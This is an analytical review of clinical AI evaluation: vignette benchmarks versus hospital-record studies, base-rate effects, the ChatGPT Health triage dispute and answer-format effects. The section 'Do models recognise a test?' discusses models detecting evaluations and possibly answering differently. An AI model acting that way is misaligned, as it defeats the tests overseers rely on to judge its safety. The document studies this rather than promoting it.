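In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 benchmarks and separated those that test knowledge from those that test practice. They counted 21 knowledge benchmarks, 15 practice benchmarks and 3 hybrids, although the labels in their list add up to 19, 17 and 3. They reported that leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge and 45% to 69% on practice, and concluded that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies" for readiness.

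The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The scores come from different models and measure different things, such as correct answers in one benchmark and points on a marking scheme in another. The review's more detailed comparison lists no exam benchmark score above 79%. Some of the "practice" benchmarks also consist of exam questions, including one benchmark drawn from the Swedish medical licensing exam. The lowest practice score, 45.8%, was low because the benchmark used difficult cases published in medical journals, on which practising physicians averaged 20%. Gong and colleagues express low certainty about comparisons between benchmarks.

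Alaa and colleagues want researchers to check each benchmark for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A hospital could compare scores on a public benchmark with scores on its own records and publish only the result, so patient data would stay in the hospital. They defend benchmarks against critics who would rather measure clinical benefit directly, because few researchers can install a model in a hospital.

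### What each objection predicts

One objection is that vignettes mislead mainly because they supply the facts. If so, systems should do worse on real records and in conversation, and giving them the missing facts should recover most of the lost performance. The objection would be weaker if systems did as well on untidy notes as on vignettes, or if they still did badly on real cases when given every relevant fact.

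If scores depend on how the evaluator builds the test, changing the answer format for the same case should affect scores about as much as changing the model, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. This objection would be weaker if scores held steady across formats, or if systems almost always performed worse in deployment than on vignettes.

If benefit depends mainly on what people do with the advice, better advice should often leave outcomes unchanged, and vignette scores should be a poor guide to when advice helps. This should matter a great deal in court, where a judge can ignore an accurate risk score, and less at a bank where a model approves loans without anyone having to act on its advice. Randomized studies would be strong evidence against this objection if the systems with higher vignette scores also helped patients more.

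Alaa and colleagues mention a worry separate from these objections, that a fixed benchmark becomes less relevant as patient populations and drugs change. Tests of a credit model on past borrowers or an investment rule on past prices could also become less relevant over time, however realistic they were at first.

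## Does the written case contain what a real case contains?

If vignettes make AI systems look better by supplying the facts, the same systems should do worse on real hospital records, and worse still when they must decide what information to request. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, using the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

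In one version of the test, the model received the history of the illness, the physical examination, the relevant laboratory results and the imaging reports all at once. In the other, it started with only the history and had to request each further examination or test. Data rules barred the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and other models built on it.

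The three general-purpose models were right in 58.8%, 65.1% and 67.8% of cases when given all the information, and in 45.5%, 53.9% and 54.9% when they had to ask for it. Having to ask therefore lowered their accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points, which is consistent with the objection. But they did badly even when given every relevant fact. On 80 of the full-information cases, three doctors in training in Germany averaged 87.5% and a senior American doctor scored 92.5%, while the models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. Llama 2 and two medical models derived from it had matched or beaten ChatGPT on licensing exam questions.

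Too much information was part of the problem. The chat version of Llama 2 gained 18.5 points on cholecystitis when the researchers gave it only the history and the imaging reports. On pancreatitis, its accuracy varied by up to 18 points depending on the order of the same facts. It also labelled only 26.5% of abnormally low laboratory results as low, even when the normal range was printed beside the number. A vignette that includes only the few telling results and omits the many ordinary ones would hide this weakness.

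### Newer models on records from the same hospital

Hager's results come from models that are now several generations old. The patient records came from MIMIC-IV, an anonymised database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and other teams have since used it to test newer systems.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a mock hospital record system. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. Its diagnosis matched the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 real cases covering eight diseases. It found 146 of 148 cases of appendicitis but did less well on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%).

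Doctors then worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them, four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a second group, mostly doctors in training, in 71.1%. This reverses Hager's result, and it does so in the harder setting, where the system has to gather the information itself.

The doctors may have been at a disadvantage, however. They practised in Germany and were working on American records in an unfamiliar program. The board-certified group ordered only 28.3% of the blood tests that the patients had received, compared with MIRA's 51.1%. In a hospital, a doctor can order a whole panel of blood tests in one step and see how ill the patient looks. Ferber and colleagues also can't rule out that the model was trained on MIMIC-IV, although access to the database requires registration, and they suggest treating the scores as a possible upper bound.

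In November 2026, some of Hager's team published *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a larger test built from the same database, with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases. The model has to specify each examination or test it requests, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test, which detects heart damage. The larger models scored 82% to 88%. Even a very small model, with about 2 billion parameters, scored 51.3%, close to the scores of 70-billion-parameter models on Hager's four diseases two years earlier.

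Gathering facts still seems to be harder than interpreting them. Most of the models did worse on this test than when they received all the information at once, though the cases and diseases differed between the two. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in dentistry. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, they report that models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did well on exam questions but much worse in conversations with simulated patients. They attribute this mainly to poor questioning and to losing track of the answers. The size of the drop means little, since one score is the share of correct options and the other comes from a marking scheme. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, whose model was among those tested.

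### From published puzzles to the emergency department

The best evidence that strong vignette results can carry over to real cases comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, 2026). They first tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on several sets of written cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, or one very close to it, in 88.6% of 70 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On five vignettes about managing a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors using their usual resources.

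They then took 76 real patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel and gave o1, the finished version of the model, the text in each patient's record at three points in their stay. Two attending physicians received the same text. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses per case, and two other physicians graded the lists. The graders could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model; one answered "can't tell" 94% of the time. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

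| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's results on the published puzzles overestimated its score at triage, but they correctly predicted that it would do better than doctors at this task. Its lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. If its success on vignettes had depended on complete information, we would expect its lead to be smallest there.

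The sample was small. At triage the model succeeded with 51 patients and the two physicians with 42 and 38, and by admission the model led the better physician by two patients. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reports that the comparison doctors were specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. The journal version drops the word "superhuman" and calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since emergency doctors spend much of their time deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticised the lack of any analysis of which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, and an average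 would not show it.

### Why a failure rate can exceed 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Brodeur's finding about early diagnosis. The 21 models worked through 29 staged vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and did worst at the start, when they had to list possible diagnoses.

The scoring matters a great deal here. The questions asked for every option that applied. The models replied in free text, and a medical student compared each reply with the list of options. A reply earned full credit only if it included all the correct options and none of the wrong ones, and the failure rate is the share of questions that did not earn full credit. Suppose a question has eight options and a model has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the rest. It will get all eight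 right with probability

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

so its failure rate will be 83%, although it judges four options in five correctly.

Rao and colleagues found that failure rates on the list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) often exceeded 80%, although the same models' overall accuracy across all question types was between 81% and 90%. Rao's graders would fail a list of five that contained the right diagnosis and four wrong ones, while Brodeur's would give it full marks. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the high failure rate does not mean that the models overlooked the patient's actual illness in four cases out of five.

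The models did better on final diagnoses than on early ones, but the early questions may have been harder. A final diagnosis probably has one right answer, whereas a list of possibilities has several to miss. Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. They write that clinicians "preserve uncertainty" while models settle on an answer too soon, but no clinicians took the test. Brodeur's experiment included doctors, and the model's advantage over them was greatest at the earliest stage.

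### What records leave out and give away

Real hospital notes share some of what makes vignettes easier than live patients, because a clinician has already decided what to ask, what to test and what to write down. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that discharge summaries may omit distracting observations, rival explanations and the doubts people had at the time. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a stay, when they know the diagnosis and can leave out whatever turned out not to matter.

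The record may also contain the diagnosis the model is asked to make. In Brodeur's study, the triage information included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the doctor's own assessment and plan, so some of the model's improvement from triage to admission may have come from reading the doctors' conclusions. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair, since they read the same notes. But the 81.6% on admission does not measure how well the model would do on a patient nobody had assessed yet.

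To prevent this, Hager and colleagues dropped patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had been transferred from elsewhere. They also removed the radiologist's conclusions from the imaging reports and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with a blank. But 791 of the 957 imaging reports for appendicitis still described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid, which leaves little to work out. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, a smaller study that used discharge summaries from an earlier version of the database, similarly warns that subtle details may make the diagnosis obvious even after cleaning.

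The opposite problem arises when a model requests a test that the patient never had. Hager's system replied that the result was not available, so a model might lose marks for a sensible request that the treating doctors had not thought of. Hager and colleagues argue, however, that a good model should cope with missing tests, as doctors have to. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 published cases into step-by-step exercises, instead had a language model make up a plausible result. The model under test can then request tests freely, but part of the case is invented. Schwethelm's team avoided some of the problem by choosing cases with enough evidence on file. They could require, for instance, that a heart attack patient have a recorded electrocardiogram.

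That choice also makes the cases tidier than those doctors see in practice. In Hager's data, every patient had exactly one of the four diseases, at least one abdominal scan and a recorded physical examination. Nobody had constipation, or pain that went away without an explanation. The correct diagnoses also came from the records, so an error by the treating doctors could count against a model that was right. Ferber and colleagues note that the record may omit part of the clinical picture when the patient arrived, so a match with the recorded diagnosis can misrepresent how well a system did. They therefore also compared their agent with doctors.

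### When emergencies are rare

The proportion of emergencies in a test can change the meaning of a system's alarms completely, even when the system performs just as well on each kind of case. Two measures are needed to see why. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients:

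| | Half are emergencies | 2% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 500 | 20 |
| Emergencies the tool flags | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 15.5% |

If $p$ is the proportion of emergencies, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The tool is right about 90% of patients in both columns, so its overall accuracy would not show the difference between them. On a test set made up half of emergencies, a nurse could act on nearly every alarm. At a desk where 2% of patients are emergencies, more than five alarms in six are false, and the nurse may reasonably start to ignore them. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring at the desk, where about one in 440 unflagged patients is an emergency, compared with one in ten in the test set.

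Most of the record studies could not measure false alarms of this sort because they included only patients with a disease. But Ferber and colleagues ran one test that included patients who could go home. They tested a modified version of MIRA on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), roughly half of which required admission. It recommended admission for every patient who needed it, but also for 6 of the 20 embolism patients who could safely leave. For embolism, 20 of its 26 recommendations to admit were therefore right, or 77%. If only one embolism patient in ten had needed admission and its error rates had stayed the same, 27% of those recommendations would have been right.

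### Milder and less typical cases

That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to another, but they often change with how severe and typical the cases are. This is called the spectrum effect. For example, a tool that recognises a textbook heart attack may miss one that feels like indigestion. If the tool in the table caught only 75% of the less obvious emergencies, and its specificity fell to 80% because the other patients also had worrying symptoms, just 7% of its alarms would be right at 2% prevalence.

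Brodeur's emergency patients came from the severe end of the range. According to the preprint, the researchers chose only people who were admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. This excluded patients who were sent home, although nobody knows at triage which patients those will be.

A tool's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how severe the test cases are. Semigran and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask about a person's symptoms and suggest a diagnosis or how urgently to seek care. The 45 test vignettes were divided equally between emergencies, problems that needed a doctor but not urgently, and problems people could treat at home. The advice about urgency was appropriate for 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the middle group and 33% of the mildest cases, or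 57% overall. If 5% of users had emergencies, 35% had problems in the middle group and 60% had mild ones, the advice would be appropriate only 43% of the time, mostly because the tools would send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

The result can also depend on who types in the case. In a 2022 study of whether vignettes are suitable for testing symptom checkers, El-Osta and colleagues had six people enter 139 vignettes into the same symptom checker. The resulting advice on urgency agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The symptom checker did better when the researchers widened the answer key to include a second panel of doctors' views. The researchers concluded that symptom checkers need testing with real patients.

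More realistic cases can raise the score. *The RepVig Framework* (Kopka et al., 2024) took cases from websites where people had described their own symptoms and asked for professional advice, and compared them with the standard vignettes that doctors had written. Lay people, symptom checkers and language models all judged urgency more accurately on the cases from real people, and their mistakes were more often on the side of caution. The ranking of the best symptom checkers and language models also changed, so someone choosing between them on the standard vignettes could have picked the wrong one. However, the people in these cases had written out their problem for a professional to read, and many patients at an emergency desk will say less.

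### A sepsis model at another hospital

The patient-record studies by Hager, Ferber, Schwethelm and Brodeur all used patients from Beth Israel, a large teaching hospital with its own practices for what to test and record, so good results there may not hold elsewhere.

A widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Epic, a company whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, developed the model on past records from three health systems and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

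At the alert level examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were right, partly because sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. If sepsis had occurred in half of all stays, about two in three alerts would have been right with the same sensitivity and specificity.

But case mix in this sense cannot explain the fall in the AUC, because the AUC does not depend on how common the condition is. Something else must have differed between Epic's records and Michigan's. The patients may have been less typical, staff may have recorded their care differently, or the two teams may have defined sepsis and its starting time differently. By the time Wong and colleagues published their check, hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model.

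## Does the answer format create the result?

A model can score differently on two tests that give it the same facts about the same patient, because one requires a single-letter answer and the other allows prose. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, shows how much this can matter. A team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the answer key required. Critics replied that the test itself had produced much of that figure.

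### Where the 52% comes from

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the 60 versions was run under 16 conditions, giving 960 responses. The conditions were combinations of the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance.

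Every prompt ended with the same instructions. The chatbot had to explain the situation in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose one of four letters:

- A: the patient can safely watch the problem at home
- B: an appointment with the patient's own doctor in the coming weeks is enough
- C: a doctor should see the patient within 24 to 48 hours
- D: the patient should go straight to the emergency room

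If it would normally have asked a question first, it had to choose a letter anyway.

Half the vignettes had two acceptable answers and were not counted in the 52%. Only four of the other 30 were emergencies. They covered two diagnoses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes), each with and without objective data.

| Emergency vignette | Responses less urgent than D |
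|---|---|
| Asthma, with data | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with data | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The asthma pair therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The 64 responses also contain less information than 64 independent responses would. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out in the peer review file that the 16 conditions had little effect on the advice, so the chatbot was mostly answering the same few cases repeatedly.

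The same reviewer was concerned about the small number of emergencies, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more textbook cases: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses lowers the under-triage rate to 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither this rate nor the original one estimates how often the service would miss an emergency in use, since that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The results fit this conclusion, but two diagnoses are limited evidence for it.

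Two accounts of the study omitted or misstated these details. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care, but didn't mention that there were four such vignettes. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later triage benchmark, gives the figure as 51.6% of clear emergency vignettes, which is impossible with four vignettes.

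### Objections before and after publication

The reviewer had also objected to the answer format, because real patients would not write such prompts and a chatbot might hedge if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy's team replied that they had chosen letters to make the scoring reproducible and had not tried any other wording. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations, but argued that because their vignettes were complete and well organised, performance was unlikely to be better with the incomplete messages of real users.

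OpenAI made a similar objection after publication. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the journal's reviewer had independently reached much the same view.

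### Letters and prose

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) published the first version of their reply in March as *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, both with exam-style instructions like Ramaswamy's and with messages written as a patient might type them. Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% with the patient-style messages. This version also contained the asthma experiment, in which three models did far worse when they answered with a letter than when they answered in prose. GPT-5.2, one of the three, chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

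The same models behaved differently on Ramaswamy's own asthma prompts. Across the 16 symptoms-only versions, which also required a letter, GPT-5.2 chose D every time and Claude Opus only seven times. Requiring a letter therefore doesn't consistently cause particular models to fail. Their answers also depend heavily on the wording of the case, sometimes on a single sentence. On the symptoms-only ketoacidosis prompts, Claude Opus chose D in all eight versions without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight with such a remark.

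The paper's latest version, from October 2026, adds a second, better-controlled study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models all 60 of Ramaswamy's vignettes, using the versions without added remarks or barriers to care. They also rewrote each vignette in a patient's words while keeping its facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. With the original wording, accuracy was 81.8% when models chose a letter and 80.6% when they answered in prose. The difference was clear only with the patient-style wording, where models were almost 6 points more accurate when they chose a letter.

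On the four emergency vignettes, the format made a much larger difference. The table shows how many of 12 responses, two from each model, recommended going to the emergency department now. Two language models judged the prose answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient-style message, prose | Patient-style message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
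| Ketoacidosis, with data | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with data | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

When the researchers kept the original wording but deleted the answer instructions, the rate was 35%. The same six models can therefore appear to miss anywhere from a sixth to half of these emergencies, depending on the prompt.

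This also contradicts part of the first version of the paper, which suggested more broadly that natural interaction "rescues" triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now write that this does not hold in general. They point out that the first study removed several instructions at once and that some of its patient-style messages left out measurements. They also changed the wording of the title from "not model capability, drives" to "not only model capability, shapes".

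Other instructions can matter as much as the answer format. In a single run, the researchers told models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs to see someone. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the best result in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%.

### How advice to be seen today counted as a miss

Nearly all of the difference between 50% and 21% comes from answers that a reader might not call wrong. Every prose answer that the judges marked as under-triage received a C. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models answered that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or checking was impossible.

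The judges had to reduce that plan to one letter, and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. The scale has no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so they scored "today" as C. The answer key listed only D, so this counted as a miss.

Whether that is fair depends on what the patient does, which the letter C does not show. A patient who followed the whole plan and found high ketones would go to the emergency department, as the answer key requires. One who remembered only "be seen today" might phone a clinic and wait for a call back.

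By a rough keyword count, 60% of the 720 prose answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. In a real conversation, the patient could reply, but the test ended after the first answer and scored provisional plans as if they were final.

Asking for a confidence rating does not recover the information that a letter answer leaves out. ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79.3% when its letter was correct and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for vignette difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time.

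Nobody yet knows how much of the difference between prose and letters comes from the scoring alone. The models wrote a new answer in each format, so they may have given more urgent advice when they had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe the advice as identical in both formats in one passage, but concede elsewhere that their experiment does not establish this. Language models also judged the prose, whereas the letters needed no judge. The prompts differed too, since the patient-style letter prompt forbade explanation while Ramaswamy's asked for one. Scoring the same answers in both ways would help separate these effects.

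### The product itself remains untested

Fraile Navarro's team did not test ChatGPT Health, because it was unavailable in Australia. They tested the six models through the companies' programming interfaces. These models may simply have been better at triage than ChatGPT Health, which was running on a "mini" version of GPT-5 at the time, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' log. On the asthma vignette with data, the six models chose D in all 12 responses to the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16.

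The fall from 52% to 17% therefore can't be attributed to a fairer test. The 17% comes from different models, tested with Ramaswamy's prompts, including the requirement to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the right comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same four prompts. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong, but four prompts are too few to show a difference in either direction. Their comparison of formats within the same six models is much more informative.

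One of Ramaswamy's findings does not depend on the letters. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. The team tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective data, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Fraile Navarro's team could not check this because the banner is part of the product, not the model. But these prompts followed the same exam-like template, so the banner may appear more or less often in ordinary conversations.

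Ramaswamy's team does not appear to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro. According to Mount Sinai's press release, the team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

### Was the asthma attack an emergency?

The answer key matters at least as much as the format here, because most of the 52% depends on whether asthma patients who can still speak in full sentences need to go to an emergency department now or see a doctor within two days.

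Three physicians on Ramaswamy's team independently used published guidelines to decide the correct answers, and their agreement was very high (0.90, where 1 is perfect). In the version with objective data, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. Oxygen was low, and the patient could blow out air at about 60% of the usual best speed. Carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, which can mean that a struggling patient's breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often mentioned such warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy told a reporter that anyone with medical training would send such a patient to the emergency department, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026).

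A clinician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed, and rated a model's advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours as appropriate and safe for the symptoms-only version. The clinician also re-examined 15 disputed responses to various vignettes, and the clinician's own choice fell within the answer key's accepted range on fewer than half of them. This is the opinion of one person, who belonged to the team making the argument, on a sample chosen to be difficult.

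The emergency label is less well supported for the symptoms-only version. Ramaswamy's supplement bases the label on raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced airflow, and this version omits all three measurements. It was also the only vignette that most models got wrong in every format. But this does not explain why ChatGPT Health missed the emergency 13 times out of 16 when it had the measurements.

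Ramaswamy's answer key was more lenient for 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, where it accepted either C or D. If the physicians had also accepted either answer for asthma, the headline rate would have been 16%, based on ketoacidosis alone (5 misses in 32 responses).

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* shows a similar effect in newer models answering respiratory questions. It scored answers against both a single best level of urgency and a wider set of acceptable levels. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the best level in 77.3% of responses and an acceptable one in 88.7%. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The cases differ from Ramaswamy's, so the figures do not show whether ChatGPT Health has improved.

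### Where the format acts inside a model

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three smaller open-weight models, which researchers can download and examine internally. They used the same 60 cases in patient-style wording. The smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, scored 17 percentage points higher when it answered in prose than when it answered with a letter. A larger Gemma 3 scored 10 points lower in prose. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

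The smallest model's errors came partly from which letter stood for which advice. When the researchers shuffled the letters, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it reached when answering in prose. Its wrong answers were usually one step away from the right one. For example, it would choose the letter for "in the next few weeks" but recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when it answered in prose.

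The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the case was an emergency. While the models were processing the case, the classifier's AUC was at least 0.95 for all three. Just before the models gave their letter answers, it had fallen to 0.84 for the larger Gemma and to 0.53, little better than guessing, for Qwen. So the models' activity contained information about urgency, but by then it was harder to detect, at least for this classifier.

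That does not explain the difference between the formats. The AUC fell just as far when the models were about to answer in prose. The AUC during reading also had to be nearly the same in both formats, because the answer instructions came after the case and the models process text in order. When the researchers suppressed the internal features most closely tied to the letter format, or pushed the model's activity away from that format, at most two of 60 answers changed. They present the results as evidence about where the format has its effect and do not identify the cause.

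### Do models recognise a test?

The researchers used a tool that turns the larger Gemma model's internal activity into short descriptions. In all 60 cases, the main subject of the descriptions from just before the model chose a letter was the multiple-choice format, and the medical content was secondary. One began "Structured quiz format". A model might answer differently if it processes a prompt as a quiz rather than as a message from a worried patient. That would be a problem for any vignette test, however accurate its medical content.

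Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera wrote in March that Ramaswamy's prompt was an unmistakable sign of an evaluation, but they did not measure whether any model recognised it. Their later results don't settle the question either. On the emergency vignettes, the models recommended the emergency department more often when they had to answer with a letter. The models may have recognised an exam and chosen the safe option, or the letter format may have stopped them from giving a conditional answer.

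There is better evidence that models can recognise tests in general. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or change its answer if it does.

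Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that a bare test case can miss behaviour that appears in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had models decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, the instruction no longer prevented bias. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black and female applicants. The models may have behaved differently because the bare version resembled a test, but the added details could also have changed their decisions directly.

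Neither study measured whether a model gives different medical, legal or financial advice when it recognises a test. Still, the hiring result is a reason for caution about Ramaswamy and colleagues' reassuring finding that race made no significant difference to under-triage. In vignettes where the patient needed a doctor within two days and there was a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few errors, they cannot rule out a difference large enough to matter. The prompts also conveyed race by adding one word, "Black", to an otherwise identical description, so the comparison is weak evidence about patients whose messages differ in other ways too.

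## What happens when people use the system

A model that answers well in every format still can't help a patient who leaves out the main symptom, or who reads good advice but settles on something else. Bean and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much these problems reduce the benefit of a model's answers. Between August and October 2024, they randomly assigned the participants, who reflected the UK's adult population, to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home.

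Most participants worked through two of the ten scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four doctors who hadn't written the scenarios and didn't know the intended answers listed the conditions they would consider. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition from the doctors' combined list.

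| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with any of the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The 47% figure comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and is consistent with the odds ratio in the paper. Chatbot users were therefore clearly worse than the control group at naming a condition, but about as good at deciding where to go for help. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o users were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

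### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss happened before the model replied. Bean and colleagues found that 16 participants' opening messages were incomplete, and nine of those participants did not add symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. One seems to have withheld details to check the model's suggestions against them.

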